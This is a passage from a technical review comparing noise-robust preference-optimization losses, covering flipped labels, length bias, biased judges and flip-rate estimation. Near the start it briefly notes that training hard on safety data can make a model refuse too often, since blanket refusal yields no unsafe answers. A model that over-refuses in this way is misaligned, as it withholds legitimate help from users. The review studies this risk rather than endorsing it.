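The differences between methods are much larger than the effect of the flips. CompassDPO led DPO by almost 16 points without added flips, and both CompassDPO and Dr. DPO did better with 30% flips than DPO did with none. Most of their advantage must come from something other than tolerance of the added noise. One possibility is that they push the model more strongly toward safe answers. In runs without added flips on the larger Llama-3-8B, the win rates were 59.5% for cDPO, 69.2% for DPO and 82.1% for rDPO, which is the order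 one would expect if losses that move the model further produce higher win rates.

Pushing a model hard on safety data risks making it refuse too often, because a model that refuses every request gives no unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CompassDPO doesn't specifically address this problem.

Dr. DPO does well here but did poorly on Vicuna, so its rank depends heavily on the data and the training recipe. The largest model tested with added flips, Qwen2.5-7B, has only 7 billion parameters. Each of the four papers reports its own method as the best or level with the best.

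### How flipped labels can beat clean ones

Oddly, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO trained on labels with 30% random flips beat DPO trained on the original labels. The obvious explanation is that the original labels also contain errors, which these methods correct too. If the reward model in the check by Cho and colleagues is right, about 23% of UltraFeedback labels are wrong before any are flipped, and flipping 30% at random raises the share to 39%.

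Correcting natural errors could explain a lead at a flip rate of zero, but not why the lead holds or even grows as the flip rate rises. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO flagged only 30% of the flips and 13% of the untouched pairs. If it had deleted every flagged pair, about 26% of the remaining labels would still have been flips. Based on its results at 20% and 30%, DPO would win about 38% of comparisons at a flip rate of 26%, while RW-DPO won 55% at a flip rate of 30%.

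PLC-DPO's corrections seem even less selective. Luo and colleagues recomputed them from the final model and found that flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, exactly what random corrections would give. Cho and colleagues, however, had reported an average flip weight of 0.47 on injected flips and 0.20 on other pairs at a flip rate of 20%. Their figures accumulate over training, whereas Luo and colleagues' final model had seen every pair twice and may have partly memorized the flipped labels. The recomputation therefore doesn't prove that PLC-DPO missed the flips during training. For RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues used weights from during the second epoch, and 26–51% of the correction fell on flipped pairs.

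If RW-DPO and PLC-DPO move the model further from its starting point than DPO does, that would explain more of the pattern. Under DPO, flipped labels limit this movement because they produce the strongest gradients against what the model has learned. RW-DPO weakens those gradients, and Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting makes the margins larger with each refit. PLC-DPO can also reverse labels that the model contradicts, which reinforces what the model has already learned, and this is mostly right when flips are random. Consistent with this explanation, Cho and colleagues found that removing the reversal cut PLC-DPO's average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6% on data without added flips. Training plain DPO until it had moved equally far from the starting model would show how much of the lead depends on distance alone.

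This would also mean that the two methods are not regularizers, which keep a model close to its starting point. cDPO, the regularizer in these tests, did worst on UltraFeedback.

The judge may also explain some of the lead. As the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, RW-DPO's ranking accuracy on clean held-out labels fell from 65.1% to 61.2%, while its win rate, as scored by the reward model, rose from 52.8% to 55.1%. PLC-DPO's flip weights predicted the disagreements of an "independent" reward model, but Cho and colleagues cite the same paper for that model and for their judge. If a method shifts training toward that reward model's preferences, its win rate rises whether or not the original labels were wrong.

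GPT-4.1 mini also favored methods trained on flipped labels over clean-label DPO in the safety tests, so the effect isn't limited to one reward model, but its size depends on the judge. The 7-billion-parameter PLC-DPO model trained without added flips had a win rate on Vicuna of 76.9% with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

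## Experiments with flips that follow a pattern

Random flips don't favor any particular kind of answer, so experiments with them can't show whether a loss is robust to errors that share a cause. Several researchers have therefore chosen which labels to flip based on the content of the pairs. How informative such a test is about shared errors depends partly on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones on any kind of pair, because otherwise the better answer still gets most of the labels. It also depends on whether the wrong labels favor the same kind of answer, as they would if annotators liked long answers, or whether only the error rate changes from pair to pair.

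Luo and colleagues ran two such tests in simulations. The other three tests used language models. One is from *When Human Preferences Flip*, one is from the developers of PLC-DPO, and one is from *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), which proposes a loss called GAPO.

| Test | Which labels the researchers flip | Can most labels of one kind be wrong? | Do the errors favor one kind of answer? |
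|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO, clear-cut pairs | Some labels on pairs with a large true margin | No | No |
| RW-DPO, irrelevant feature | Mostly pairs with a high value on the feature | Yes | Only indirectly |
| PLC-DPO, hard pairs | Labels on hard pairs | Possibly | Not by design |
| FA-DPO | Every pair above a cutoff score | Yes, all of them | No |
| GAPO, length | Pairs chosen by length, so that short answers win | Probably, at high flip rates | Yes |

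### Strength and direction

In the simulations by Luo and colleagues, each pair is a list of 10 or 50 numbers that describe how the two answers differ. The true margin is a weighted sum of these numbers, and each loss is used to estimate the weights from a dataset of 2,000 or 8,000 pairs. Because the researchers chose the true weights, they could measure two errors. The relative error is the distance between the learned and the true weights, divided by the size of the true weights. The angle error is the angle between the two sets of weights, which does not depend on their overall size.

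Suppose only accuracy matters, but the model learns to give length two thirds as much weight as accuracy. Its angle error is then about 34 degrees. Multiplying both weights by ten would make the model's preferences much stronger, but would not change the angle or the ranking of any pair.

Under random flips, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, rDPO cuts the relative error from DPO's 0.632 to 0.406. Both methods have an angle error of 0.383 radians, or 22 degrees. rDPO therefore restores the strength of the preferences, which random flips had weakened, but doesn't change what the model prefers. cDPO weakens the preferences further and has a relative error of 0.674.

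A shared bias changes what the model prefers, so the angle is the most direct measure of whether a loss repairs the damage.

### Flips tied to an irrelevant feature

In their second design, Luo and colleagues made flips more likely on pairs that score high on a feature unrelated to the true preference. In the draw that selects the flips, a pair two standard deviations above the average on this feature has e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of an average pair. If the feature follows a bell curve and 10% of all labels are flipped, about three quarters of the labels on such pairs are wrong.

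The table shows the angle error in degrees when the features have a skewed distribution. Each figure averages 12 settings with 100 repetitions each.

| Loss | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.9 | 24.3 | 37.0 | 58.2 |
| cDPO | 15.8 | 24.3 | 37.0 | 58.2 |
| rDPO | 15.9 | 24.5 | 37.1 | 58.2 |
| Exact likelihood | 14.3 | 22.1 | 35.9 | 58.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 14.6 | 22.6 | 36.3 | 58.8 |
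| RW-DPO | 13.9 | 21.5 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| DPO on true labels | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Averaged over the four flip rates, the angle error is 0.591 radians for DPO, 0.592 for rDPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, the best method. For DPO on true labels, it is 0.153. rDPO does reduce the relative error, from 0.666 to 0.556, so a developer who looked only at the relative error would think rDPO had partly corrected for the flips.

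RW-DPO removes 28% of the extra angle error at a flip rate of 10%, 18% at 20% and 4% at 30%. At 40%, it does no better than DPO. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that no method recovers the direction at that rate.

They describe the design as an annotator bias tied to an irrelevant feature, but this bias differs from a preference for the feature. Suppose the feature is how much longer the first answer is than the second. An annotator who prefers longer answers would choose the first answer whenever the value is high. The simulated annotator instead reverses the correct label, whichever answer is better, so many of the errors favor the shorter answer. When the features had a bell-shaped distribution, these errors balanced out, and the methods behaved as they did under random flips. The flips changed DPO's direction only when the features were skewed.

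Skewed features are also unusual in preference data. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of every difference between them, so if the order is random, the differences are symmetric around zero. They can be skewed only if the order carries information, for example if one model's answers always come first. The simulation is therefore good evidence that these losses can do little once errors have turned the direction, but weak evidence of how far real annotators' biases would turn it.

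Luo and colleagues also chose every method's settings using clean labels on a fifth of the pairs, which a developer may not have. Training on those clean labels alone might have worked better. If the other four fifths were used for training, the clean set was a quarter the size of the training set. By the usual square-root rule, training on it would give an angle error of about twice 8.8 degrees, or 18. This rough estimate is lower than the error of every method in the table trained on noisy labels at flip rates of 20% or more.

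### Errors on clear-cut pairs

The robust losses did much better when Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on clear-cut pairs, as careless annotators might by clicking the wrong button. In the main version, the researchers flipped 5% or 10% of all labels, choosing only from pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. They kept the flip rate among these pairs below about 40%, so correct labels were always in the majority.

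DPO's angle error was 8.6 degrees, compared with 4.5 for DPO on true labels. RW-DPO reduced it to 5.3, removing about four fifths of the extra error. The exact likelihood also reached 5.3, and PLC-DPO reached 6.4. rDPO, at 8.4, barely improved on DPO. It applies the same correction to every pair, while RW-DPO, the exact likelihood and PLC-DPO give less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, as nearly all the flipped labels did.

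RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's flip weights flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 15% of the correct ones, so only 35% of the labels they flagged were actually flipped.

Luo and colleagues also tested trimming, which drops the pairs that the model contradicts most. On the clear-cut flips, trimming had an angle error of 5.4 degrees, nearly as good as RW-DPO's. But on data without flips, its relative error was 0.722, compared with 0.162 for DPO and 0.178 for RW-DPO, probably because trimming removes honest minority labels, which makes the model overconfident. With 40% feature-dependent flips, the most harmful pattern, trimming had an angle error of 59.4 degrees, slightly worse than DPO's.

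### Hard pairs and forced ties

Cho and colleagues flipped labels on hard pairs and tracked the internal weights of their method, PLC-DPO, in Qwen2.5-7B. As the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%, the average weight for "flipped" rose from 0.27 to 0.47, and the average weight for "clean" fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

But the low AUROC figures from the same test showed that it didn't reliably identify the right pairs. The test doesn't measure whether the model's answers improved.

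Wrong labels may have outnumbered right ones on the hard pairs, depending on how many pairs count as hard. If half the pairs were hard, an overall flip rate of 30% would reverse 60% of the labels on them. Either way, difficulty determines which pairs are mislabeled, but not which kind of answer the errors favor.

Forced ties are a borderline case because the label on a tied pair is random. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs whose answers had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%. RE-PO's win rate against DPO at 30% was 51.6%. Part of PLC-DPO's rise may come from DPO getting worse.

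They also checked the tie weights on MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most of them declared a tie. The averages are in the right order, but they differ too little for a developer to learn much about any single pair from its tie weight.

### Reversing every label of one kind

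FA-DPO has the most impressive results of any method on patterned flips. The test in *When Human Preferences Flip* generates the flips in three steps:

1. It sets up a randomly initialized logistic model on the features that FA-DPO uses, which cover length, log-probability and implied reward.
2. It adjusts the model until the desired share of pairs has a score of at least 0.8.
3. It flips the label on every pair that reaches this score and on no others.

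The flip rate is therefore 100% on some kinds of pairs and zero on the rest. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, trained on 42,500 pairs from HH_Golden, ranked clean test pairs correctly. In this dataset, the chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart, and without flips all five methods scored between 97% and 100%.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
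| DPO | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 93.2 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| ROPO | 93.3 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

If the test pairs resemble the training pairs, a model that learned every wrong label as if it were correct would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Models trained with DPO, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO come close to these scores from a flip rate of 30% upward. They learned the pattern in the errors, and ROPO's filter failed to remove it. rDPO kept some advantage at 10% and 20%, but had the lowest score at 40%.

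The results on UltraFeedback were similar. At a flip rate of 40%, Pythia-1B scored 51.9% with DPO, 47.7% with rDPO and 70.8% with FA-DPO. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.0% with DPO and 78.9% with FA-DPO, and Mistral-7B scored 62.1% and 78.5%.

Win rates against the starting model were less regular. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate with Pythia-1B was 67.0% without flips and 64.4% with 40% flips, although its ranking accuracy had fallen almost to chance. On HH_Golden, 10% flips cut DPO's win rate from 87.0% to 34.1% but lowered its ranking accuracy by only about 5 points. FA-DPO's win rate on HH_Golden stayed between 78.6% and 88.9% at every flip rate.

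The flip generator suits FA-DPO well, since FA-DPO's regression has the same logistic form. To make the test less favorable, *When Human Preferences Flip* gave that regression only the two length features. But the log-probability features it left out largely measure length too, because they use each answer's total log-probability, which falls with every added word. The paper reports that FA-DPO's predicted flip probabilities closely matched the real flips.

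The flips are also easier to correct than the human errors that motivate the method. The argument for using length is that long answers tire annotators. A tired annotator might guess, which produces flip rates of up to one half, but is unlikely to pick the worse answer every time. If every label on long pairs is wrong, a method that discovers this can reverse them and recover all the information, which is impossible if the labels are random.

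Neither the generator nor FA-DPO uses information about which answer is longer. So the test shows that FA-DPO can find the kinds of pairs that have wrong labels, but not that it can correct a preference for long answers.

### Flips that favor short answers

Cho, Kim and Kim come closest to testing how a shared bias affects a language model. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues and chose which labels to flip by answer length, so that the training data favored shorter answers. They then measured how often each model ranked test pairs correctly, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

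| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

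Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips and at a 10% rate of length-based flips. At length-based rates of 20% and above, it did worse than both DPO and guessing. This fits the theory, because once the model has learned to prefer short answers, Dr. DPO gives less weight to the labels that could correct it.

Suppose the longer answer was originally preferred in half the pairs and all the flips hit those pairs. At an overall flip rate of 20%, 40% of the labels in that half are wrong. This is still a minority, but 70% of all labels in the dataset now favor the shorter answer, so a model that learns length before subtler features can already go wrong. At a flip rate of 30%, 60% of the labels in the affected half are wrong, and further training would not help.

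Dr. DPO's score of 44.9% at the highest flip rate also suggests that the model had learned to choose by length. A model that always chose the shorter answer would get this score if the longer answer was preferred in 55.1% of the test pairs.

At each step, GAPO briefly moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the current batch's average margin fastest, and measures how far each pair's margin falls. It then restores the parameters and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fell most, on the theory that such preferences are fragile. GAPO uses SimPO's length-normalized margin, so it also differs from DPO in ways unrelated to noise.

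The method doesn't identify flips very sharply. With 20% random flips, wrong labels had weights 16.9% lower on average than correct ones by the end of the first pass through the data. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% had flipped labels.

GAPO's advantage over Dr. DPO on length-based flips may arise because a pair's margin falls further when its gradient points in the same direction as the rest of the batch. If many pairs push the model toward short answers, GAPO can therefore reduce their weight, while Dr. DPO increases it. Cho, Kim and Kim derive the effect of the gradient's direction but don't use it to explain this result.

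At a flip rate of 20%, GAPO still lost 51% of its accuracy above guessing when flips were based on length, compared with 11% when they were random. At 40%, it only tied with DPO, at 52.0%. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since DPO scored higher with 20% and 30% length-based flips than with 10%.

The comparison leaves out cDPO, rDPO and every loss that estimates which labels are wrong. A useful next experiment would be to train FA-DPO on these flips, with an extra feature that records whether the labeled winner is the shorter answer. The closest existing evidence is the summarization experiment by Fisch and colleagues, who also had to know in advance that length was the problem.

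## Results on ordinary preference data and the choice of a flip rate

Ordinary preference datasets don't mark which labels are flipped, so a developer has to guess or estimate the flip rate ε. For the same reason, a better score for a robust loss doesn't prove that the loss corrected any mistakes.

### How noisy ordinary labels are

Papers on robust losses often state that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. Liang and colleagues give this range and cite seven works for it, including the study by Gao and colleagues, a Google paper on replacing human labelers with AI, the paper that introduced UltraFeedback, and Meta's report on Llama 2. They count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, so the range is not an estimate of the flip rate. They later put the noise at 20–30%, citing only Gao and colleagues, to explain why ROPO drops a fifth of the pairs.

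Estimates of the flip rate are usually based on how often two labelers disagree, but the disagreement rate is not the flip rate. If every pair has a clear winner and two labelers err independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 20% then means a flip rate of 11%, and 40% means 28%. If the labelers disagree only because their tastes differ, the flip rate is zero. If they share a bias, they often agree on the wrong answer, and the flip rate can be higher than this formula gives.

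Liang and colleagues also warn that 10 more points of noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30 points. Their source, Gao and colleagues, found drops of 20–30 points only at noise rates above 40%. Below 30%, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points.

Human annotators often disagree. Cho and colleagues grouped the pairs in MultiPref and counted 4,413 with unanimous annotators, 4,774 with divergent ones and 1,274 where most annotators declared a tie. Only 42% of the pairs were unanimous, but we can't tell from this how many labels were mistakes.

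The reward model's disagreement with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels similarly does not determine how many labels are wrong. If the reward model errs on 10% of pairs, independently of the labels, the labels are wrong on 16%. If it errs on 15%, they are wrong on 11%, and if it errs on 22.9%, they could all be correct. Errors shared by the reward model and the labels would raise the labels' true flip rate without adding disagreement.

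Position bias is the easiest of these error patterns to measure, because a researcher can swap the answers and ask again. The verdicts of Jha's three model judges changed on 23.7% to 44.6% of items after a swap. Unless the answers are tied, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that sees each pair once, in random order, would err on about half of those items, or 12–22% of all items, from position alone. Random ordering keeps these errors from favoring one kind of answer.

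Length and style are harder to study than position because they are harder to remove from an answer than its position is to swap. Zhang and colleagues traced most human disagreements to factors such as verbosity and underspecified prompts, but a bias that all annotators share doesn't produce disagreement. Panels of model judges give indirect evidence of shared errors. For the ten judges that Hossain and colleagues tested on UltraFeedback, the average error correlation works out to about 0.22, which suggests common causes but doesn't identify them.

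### PLC-DPO's 57 comparisons

Using unaltered labels, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, HH-Golden and Nectar-60k, and Qwen2.5-7B alone on ORPO-mix-40k. With up to seven benchmarks per model, this gave 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The table shows average win rates against DPO trained on the same data, so 50 means no gain.

| Method | UltraFeedback (21) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar (14) | ORPO-mix (7) | All 57 | Worst of 57 |
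|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 36.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 12.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 41.2 |

On UltraFeedback, only PLC-DPO and ROPO clearly beat DPO. Across all four datasets, ROPO's average drops to 46.7%, while the average for the baseline called "rDPO", which may be the length-regularized R-DPO, rises to 55.5%. That rise comes from the HH-Golden dataset, without whose 15 combinations rDPO averages 47.1% and PLC-DPO 55.6%.

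PLC-DPO's gains over DPO don't correspond to the amount of noise in the data. The two methods perform about equally well on Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean. They interpret this as a sign that PLC-DPO leaves reliable labels alone. But its largest gain, a 24-point lead over DPO, is on HH-Golden, where the better answer is easy to recognize. Such a dataset has few wrong labels to correct, so the gain probably comes from something else, such as a stronger push toward the preferred answers.

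ROPO's results suggest that treating clean labels as noisy can substantially hurt performance. With Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar, its win rate against DPO over three benchmarks was 25.9% when both methods trained on the original labels and 69.3% when both trained on labels of which Cho and colleagues had flipped 30%. Clean labels can't fully explain the low win rate on Nectar, because ROPO nearly matched DPO on ORPO-mix.

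A method can also beat DPO on UltraFeedback without addressing label noise. RSO, which is based on rejection sampling, averaged 58.1% with Qwen2.5-7B across the seven benchmarks, compared with 59.3% for ROPO and 63.3% for PLC-DPO. Cho and colleagues tested cDPO on three models, and it averaged about 46% on each.

The 57 results are not fully independent, because they come from only ten trained models per method, each tested on several benchmarks with the same judge. In a separate check, DPO runs that differed only in their random seed had win rates with a standard deviation of about 3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and on UltraFeedback prompts. The small differences between Dr. DPO, γ-PO and DPO could easily be due to chance.

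Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's older helpful-harmless data, which they describe as naturally noisy. Against DPO, PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons, ROPO won 53.1% and RE-PO won 46.7%. All methods eventually got worse with further training, which they attribute to the dataset's answers being worse than what the model could already write. Correcting labels can't solve this problem, because both answers can be poor even when the label is correct.

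### Other results without added flips

*RE-PO* reports better results for its method than Cho and colleagues found. With Mistral and Llama 3 models, adding the method to DPO and three related losses improved AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7.0%. The data may explain part of the difference. RE-PO estimates how reliable each annotator is, but UltraFeedback's labels all come from GPT-4's scores, so there is only one annotator to assess.

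Liang and colleagues compared methods on three unaltered datasets with two models each, using GPT-4 as the judge. ROPO beat DPO in all six cases, by 0.5 to 22 points. rDPO did worse than DPO in all six, by 1.9 points on average. cDPO did worse than DPO in five, and averaged 5.4 points below it across all six.

The ROPO paper takes ROPO's lead as evidence that the datasets contain a lot of noise. This doesn't follow, because the lead could also come from the new training pairs that ROPO generates. In the paper's ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the loss and filter, which handle wrong labels, together scored 89.4%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%. Adding the new pairs raised the score to 91.1%.

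PLC-DPO's tie weight rises only slightly with human disagreement on MultiPref, from 0.081 to 0.100. On UltraFeedback, the flip weight distinguished ties (pairs with equal scores) from ordinary pairs slightly better than the tie weight did, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.62. PLC-DPO therefore reacts to ties partly by treating them as flips.

### When the judge shares the labels' bias

A win rate measures quality only if the judge's errors don't favor one of the models. Suppose a robust loss removes a bias toward long answers. On 40% of test prompts, the model trained with it writes a shorter and better answer than the DPO model, and on the other 60% the two are equally good. A careful judge who splits the ties evenly gives the robust model a win rate of 40% + 30% = 70%.

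Now suppose the judge has the same weakness as the labelers in the 1,000-pair example and picks the longer answer 60% of the time when the shorter one is better. The repaired model then wins only 16% + 30% = 46%, so a real improvement looks like a small loss. The same judge can also make a worse model look better than DPO. A model that writes longer and worse answers than DPO on 40% of prompts would have a win rate of 30% with an accurate judge, but it has 54% with this one.

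Random errors by the judge are much less harmful. If the judge reversed 24% of its verdicts at random, the repaired model's win rate would fall from 70% to about 60%, and the better model would still win. More test prompts would reduce the uncertainty in that case, but they would not correct the error from a biased judge.

Because reward models have biases, Cho and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO's win rate with Qwen2.5-7B was 56.8%, compared with 61.4% under the original judge. ROPO's was almost the same, at 56.5%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The result is in the same direction with the second judge, but the gain looks smaller, and the two judges may share some biases.

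Such gains are hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues found that, on unaltered UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO had better win rates than DPO but ranked held-out pairs in the labeled order less often (64.0% and 65.1%, compared with 66.7%). The two methods may have overcome errors that the training and held-out labels share, or they may have moved toward the judge's preferences. Careful human judgments on a sample of prompts, with answers of similar length counted separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

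### Estimating a flip rate from repeated labels

A developer who wants to use cDPO, rDPO or the exact likelihood still needs a value for ε. One approach is to collect two independent labels per pair and measure the disagreement rate d. Solving d = 2ε(1 − ε) gives

ε = [1 − √(1 − 2d)] / 2.

The formula assumes that disagreement comes only from independent mistakes. If 70% of labelers prefer one response and 30% prefer the other on every pair, and nobody makes a mistake, two labelers disagree 42% of the time and the estimated flip rate is 0.30, although the true rate is zero. Shared errors lower the estimate. In the 1,000-pair example, two labelers disagree on 48% of the 400 affected pairs and never on the others, so d is 19.2%. The estimate is then 0.11, less than half the true flip rate of 0.24.

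Asking the same person again on another day avoids the first problem, since a person's tastes are fairly stable. Their second label can reveal a wrong click or a misread prompt, but not a lasting preference for long answers, because the person will probably make the same choice again.

### A trusted sample of 200 pairs

A better approach is to have careful experts relabel a random sample. Suppose they relabel 200 pairs from the 1,000-pair example and disagree with 48 of the original labels. The estimated flip rate is 48/200 = 0.24, with a standard error of

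√(0.24 × 0.76 / 200) = 0.030.

The 95% confidence interval for ε runs from 0.18 to 0.30. rDPO's bonus on the margin, ε/(1 − 2ε), is 0.28 at the lower end, 0.46 at the estimate and 0.74 at the upper end. Overestimating ε is riskier than underestimating it, so a value near the lower end is safer. Halving the width of the interval would take 800 pairs.

The direction of the errors in this sample is more useful than their overall rate. All 48 errors favor the longer answer, which reveals a bias toward length. Detecting this bias takes fewer trusted labels than measuring the error rate accurately, and 50 relabeled pairs would probably be enough. They would contain about 12 errors, and if flips were random, the chance that all 12 favored the longer answer would be about 1 in 60,000.

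To correct for length, the developer needs the flip rate among pairs whose better answer is shorter. About 80 of the 200 pairs are of this kind, and 48 of them have wrong labels. The estimated flip rate is therefore 60%, with an interval from 49% to 71%, so the developer can't quite conclude that most labels in this group are wrong. On the 400 affected pairs, the better answer gets 40% of the labels. Dividing that share by one minus the flip rate gives a corrected share of 79% at the low end of the interval. Higher flip rates give larger shares, which the developer would cap at 100%. The better answer therefore wins throughout the interval, which it doesn't under plain DPO or rDPO.

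The experts' labels also contain errors. If the experts err independently on 5% of pairs, they will disagree with 26.6% of the original labels when the true flip rate is 24%. A developer who knows the 5% error rate can recover the true flip rate as (0.266 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.24. Differences in taste also raise the disagreement rate, and experts who like long answers themselves will miss many of the errors in the original labels.

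The sample must also represent the training data. Qu and colleagues compared their method, which uses no clean labels, with a version that learned its weights from a small clean set. They tested both on summarization and dialogue data with 20–40% of the labels flipped at random. The version with clean labels had a higher win rate in only two of six comparisons. They suggest this may be partly because a small set can have correct labels without representing the full range of preferences.

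### Why cross-validation can choose the wrong rate

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation: training with several values and keeping the one whose model best predicts labels left out of training. If those labels are noisy, the right value can lose this comparison even when flips are random.

Suppose everyone prefers the better answer and random flips reverse 24% of the labels. DPO learns to give the better answer a probability of 0.76, while rDPO with the correct ε learns a probability near 1, such as 0.99. On the noisy validation labels, the average logarithmic loss is 0.55 for DPO and 1.11 for rDPO, because rDPO gives the labeled answer a probability of only 0.01 on the 24% of pairs with flipped labels. Selecting by validation loss therefore favors DPO, although rDPO has learned people's real preferences.

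A developer could pass rDPO's predictions through the flip model before computing the loss, which turns a prediction of 0.99 into 0.755. The loss then falls to 0.55 and the two methods tie, because labels alone can't distinguish differences in taste from flipped labels.

Validation is misleading when label errors share a cause. The table compares a DPO model with one that gives the better answer a probability of 0.99 on every pair. In the last two rows, the DPO model was trained on the length-biased labels from the 1,000-pair example. Agreement is the share of validation labels that match the model's favored answer.

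| Validation labels | DPO: loss | DPO: agreement | Correct model: loss | Correct model: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% random flips | 0.55 | 76% | 1.11 | 76% |
| 24% flips from the length bias | 0.28 | 84% | 1.11 | 76% |
| Trusted labels | 0.37 | 60% | 0.01 | 100% |

Agreement at least favors neither model when the flips are random, but with a shared bias both measures favor the model that learned the bias. Trusted labels reverse that ranking, so a developer with 200 of them should set some aside for choosing between losses.

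### The price of assuming noise that is absent

Overestimating the flip rate ε does damage even if every label is correct. If a share p of labelers prefers an answer and none makes a mistake, cDPO learns the share (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and rDPO learns (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the margins where training would settle with many labels per pair.

| Assumed ε | cDPO, 7–3 split | rDPO, 7–3 split | cDPO, 9–1 split | rDPO, 9–1 split |
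|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 1.52 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 1.05 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | no limit | 0.66 | no limit |

cDPO makes the model too timid, while rDPO makes it overconfident. Once the assumed flip rate reaches the share of people in the minority, rDPO treats the whole minority as mistakes and the margin grows without limit.

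Luo and colleagues measured this effect in their simulation with clean labels. The relative error was 0.162 for DPO, 0.239 for cDPO, 0.250 for PLC-DPO, 0.311 for the exact likelihood and 0.445 for rDPO. RW-DPO, which doesn't assume a flip rate, came close to DPO at 0.178. These figures include errors in the strength of the preferences, so rDPO's higher error doesn't mean that it ranked many more pairs wrongly.

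They chose each method's settings on clean validation labels, which should have kept rDPO from doing worse than DPO, since the two are identical at ε = 0. The grid evidently included only positive flip rates. Adding zero requires one more training run and lets a developer with trusted validation labels find out when no correction is needed.

Methods without a flip rate have other settings that can be wrong, such as RW-DPO's cutoff for suspicion, c. In the simulations with 10% random flips, a fixed cutoff of 1.25 gave a relative error of 0.241, compared with 0.364 for uncorrected DPO. A cutoff of 0.85, which Luo and colleagues used for their language model, did worse than DPO, with an error of 0.409.
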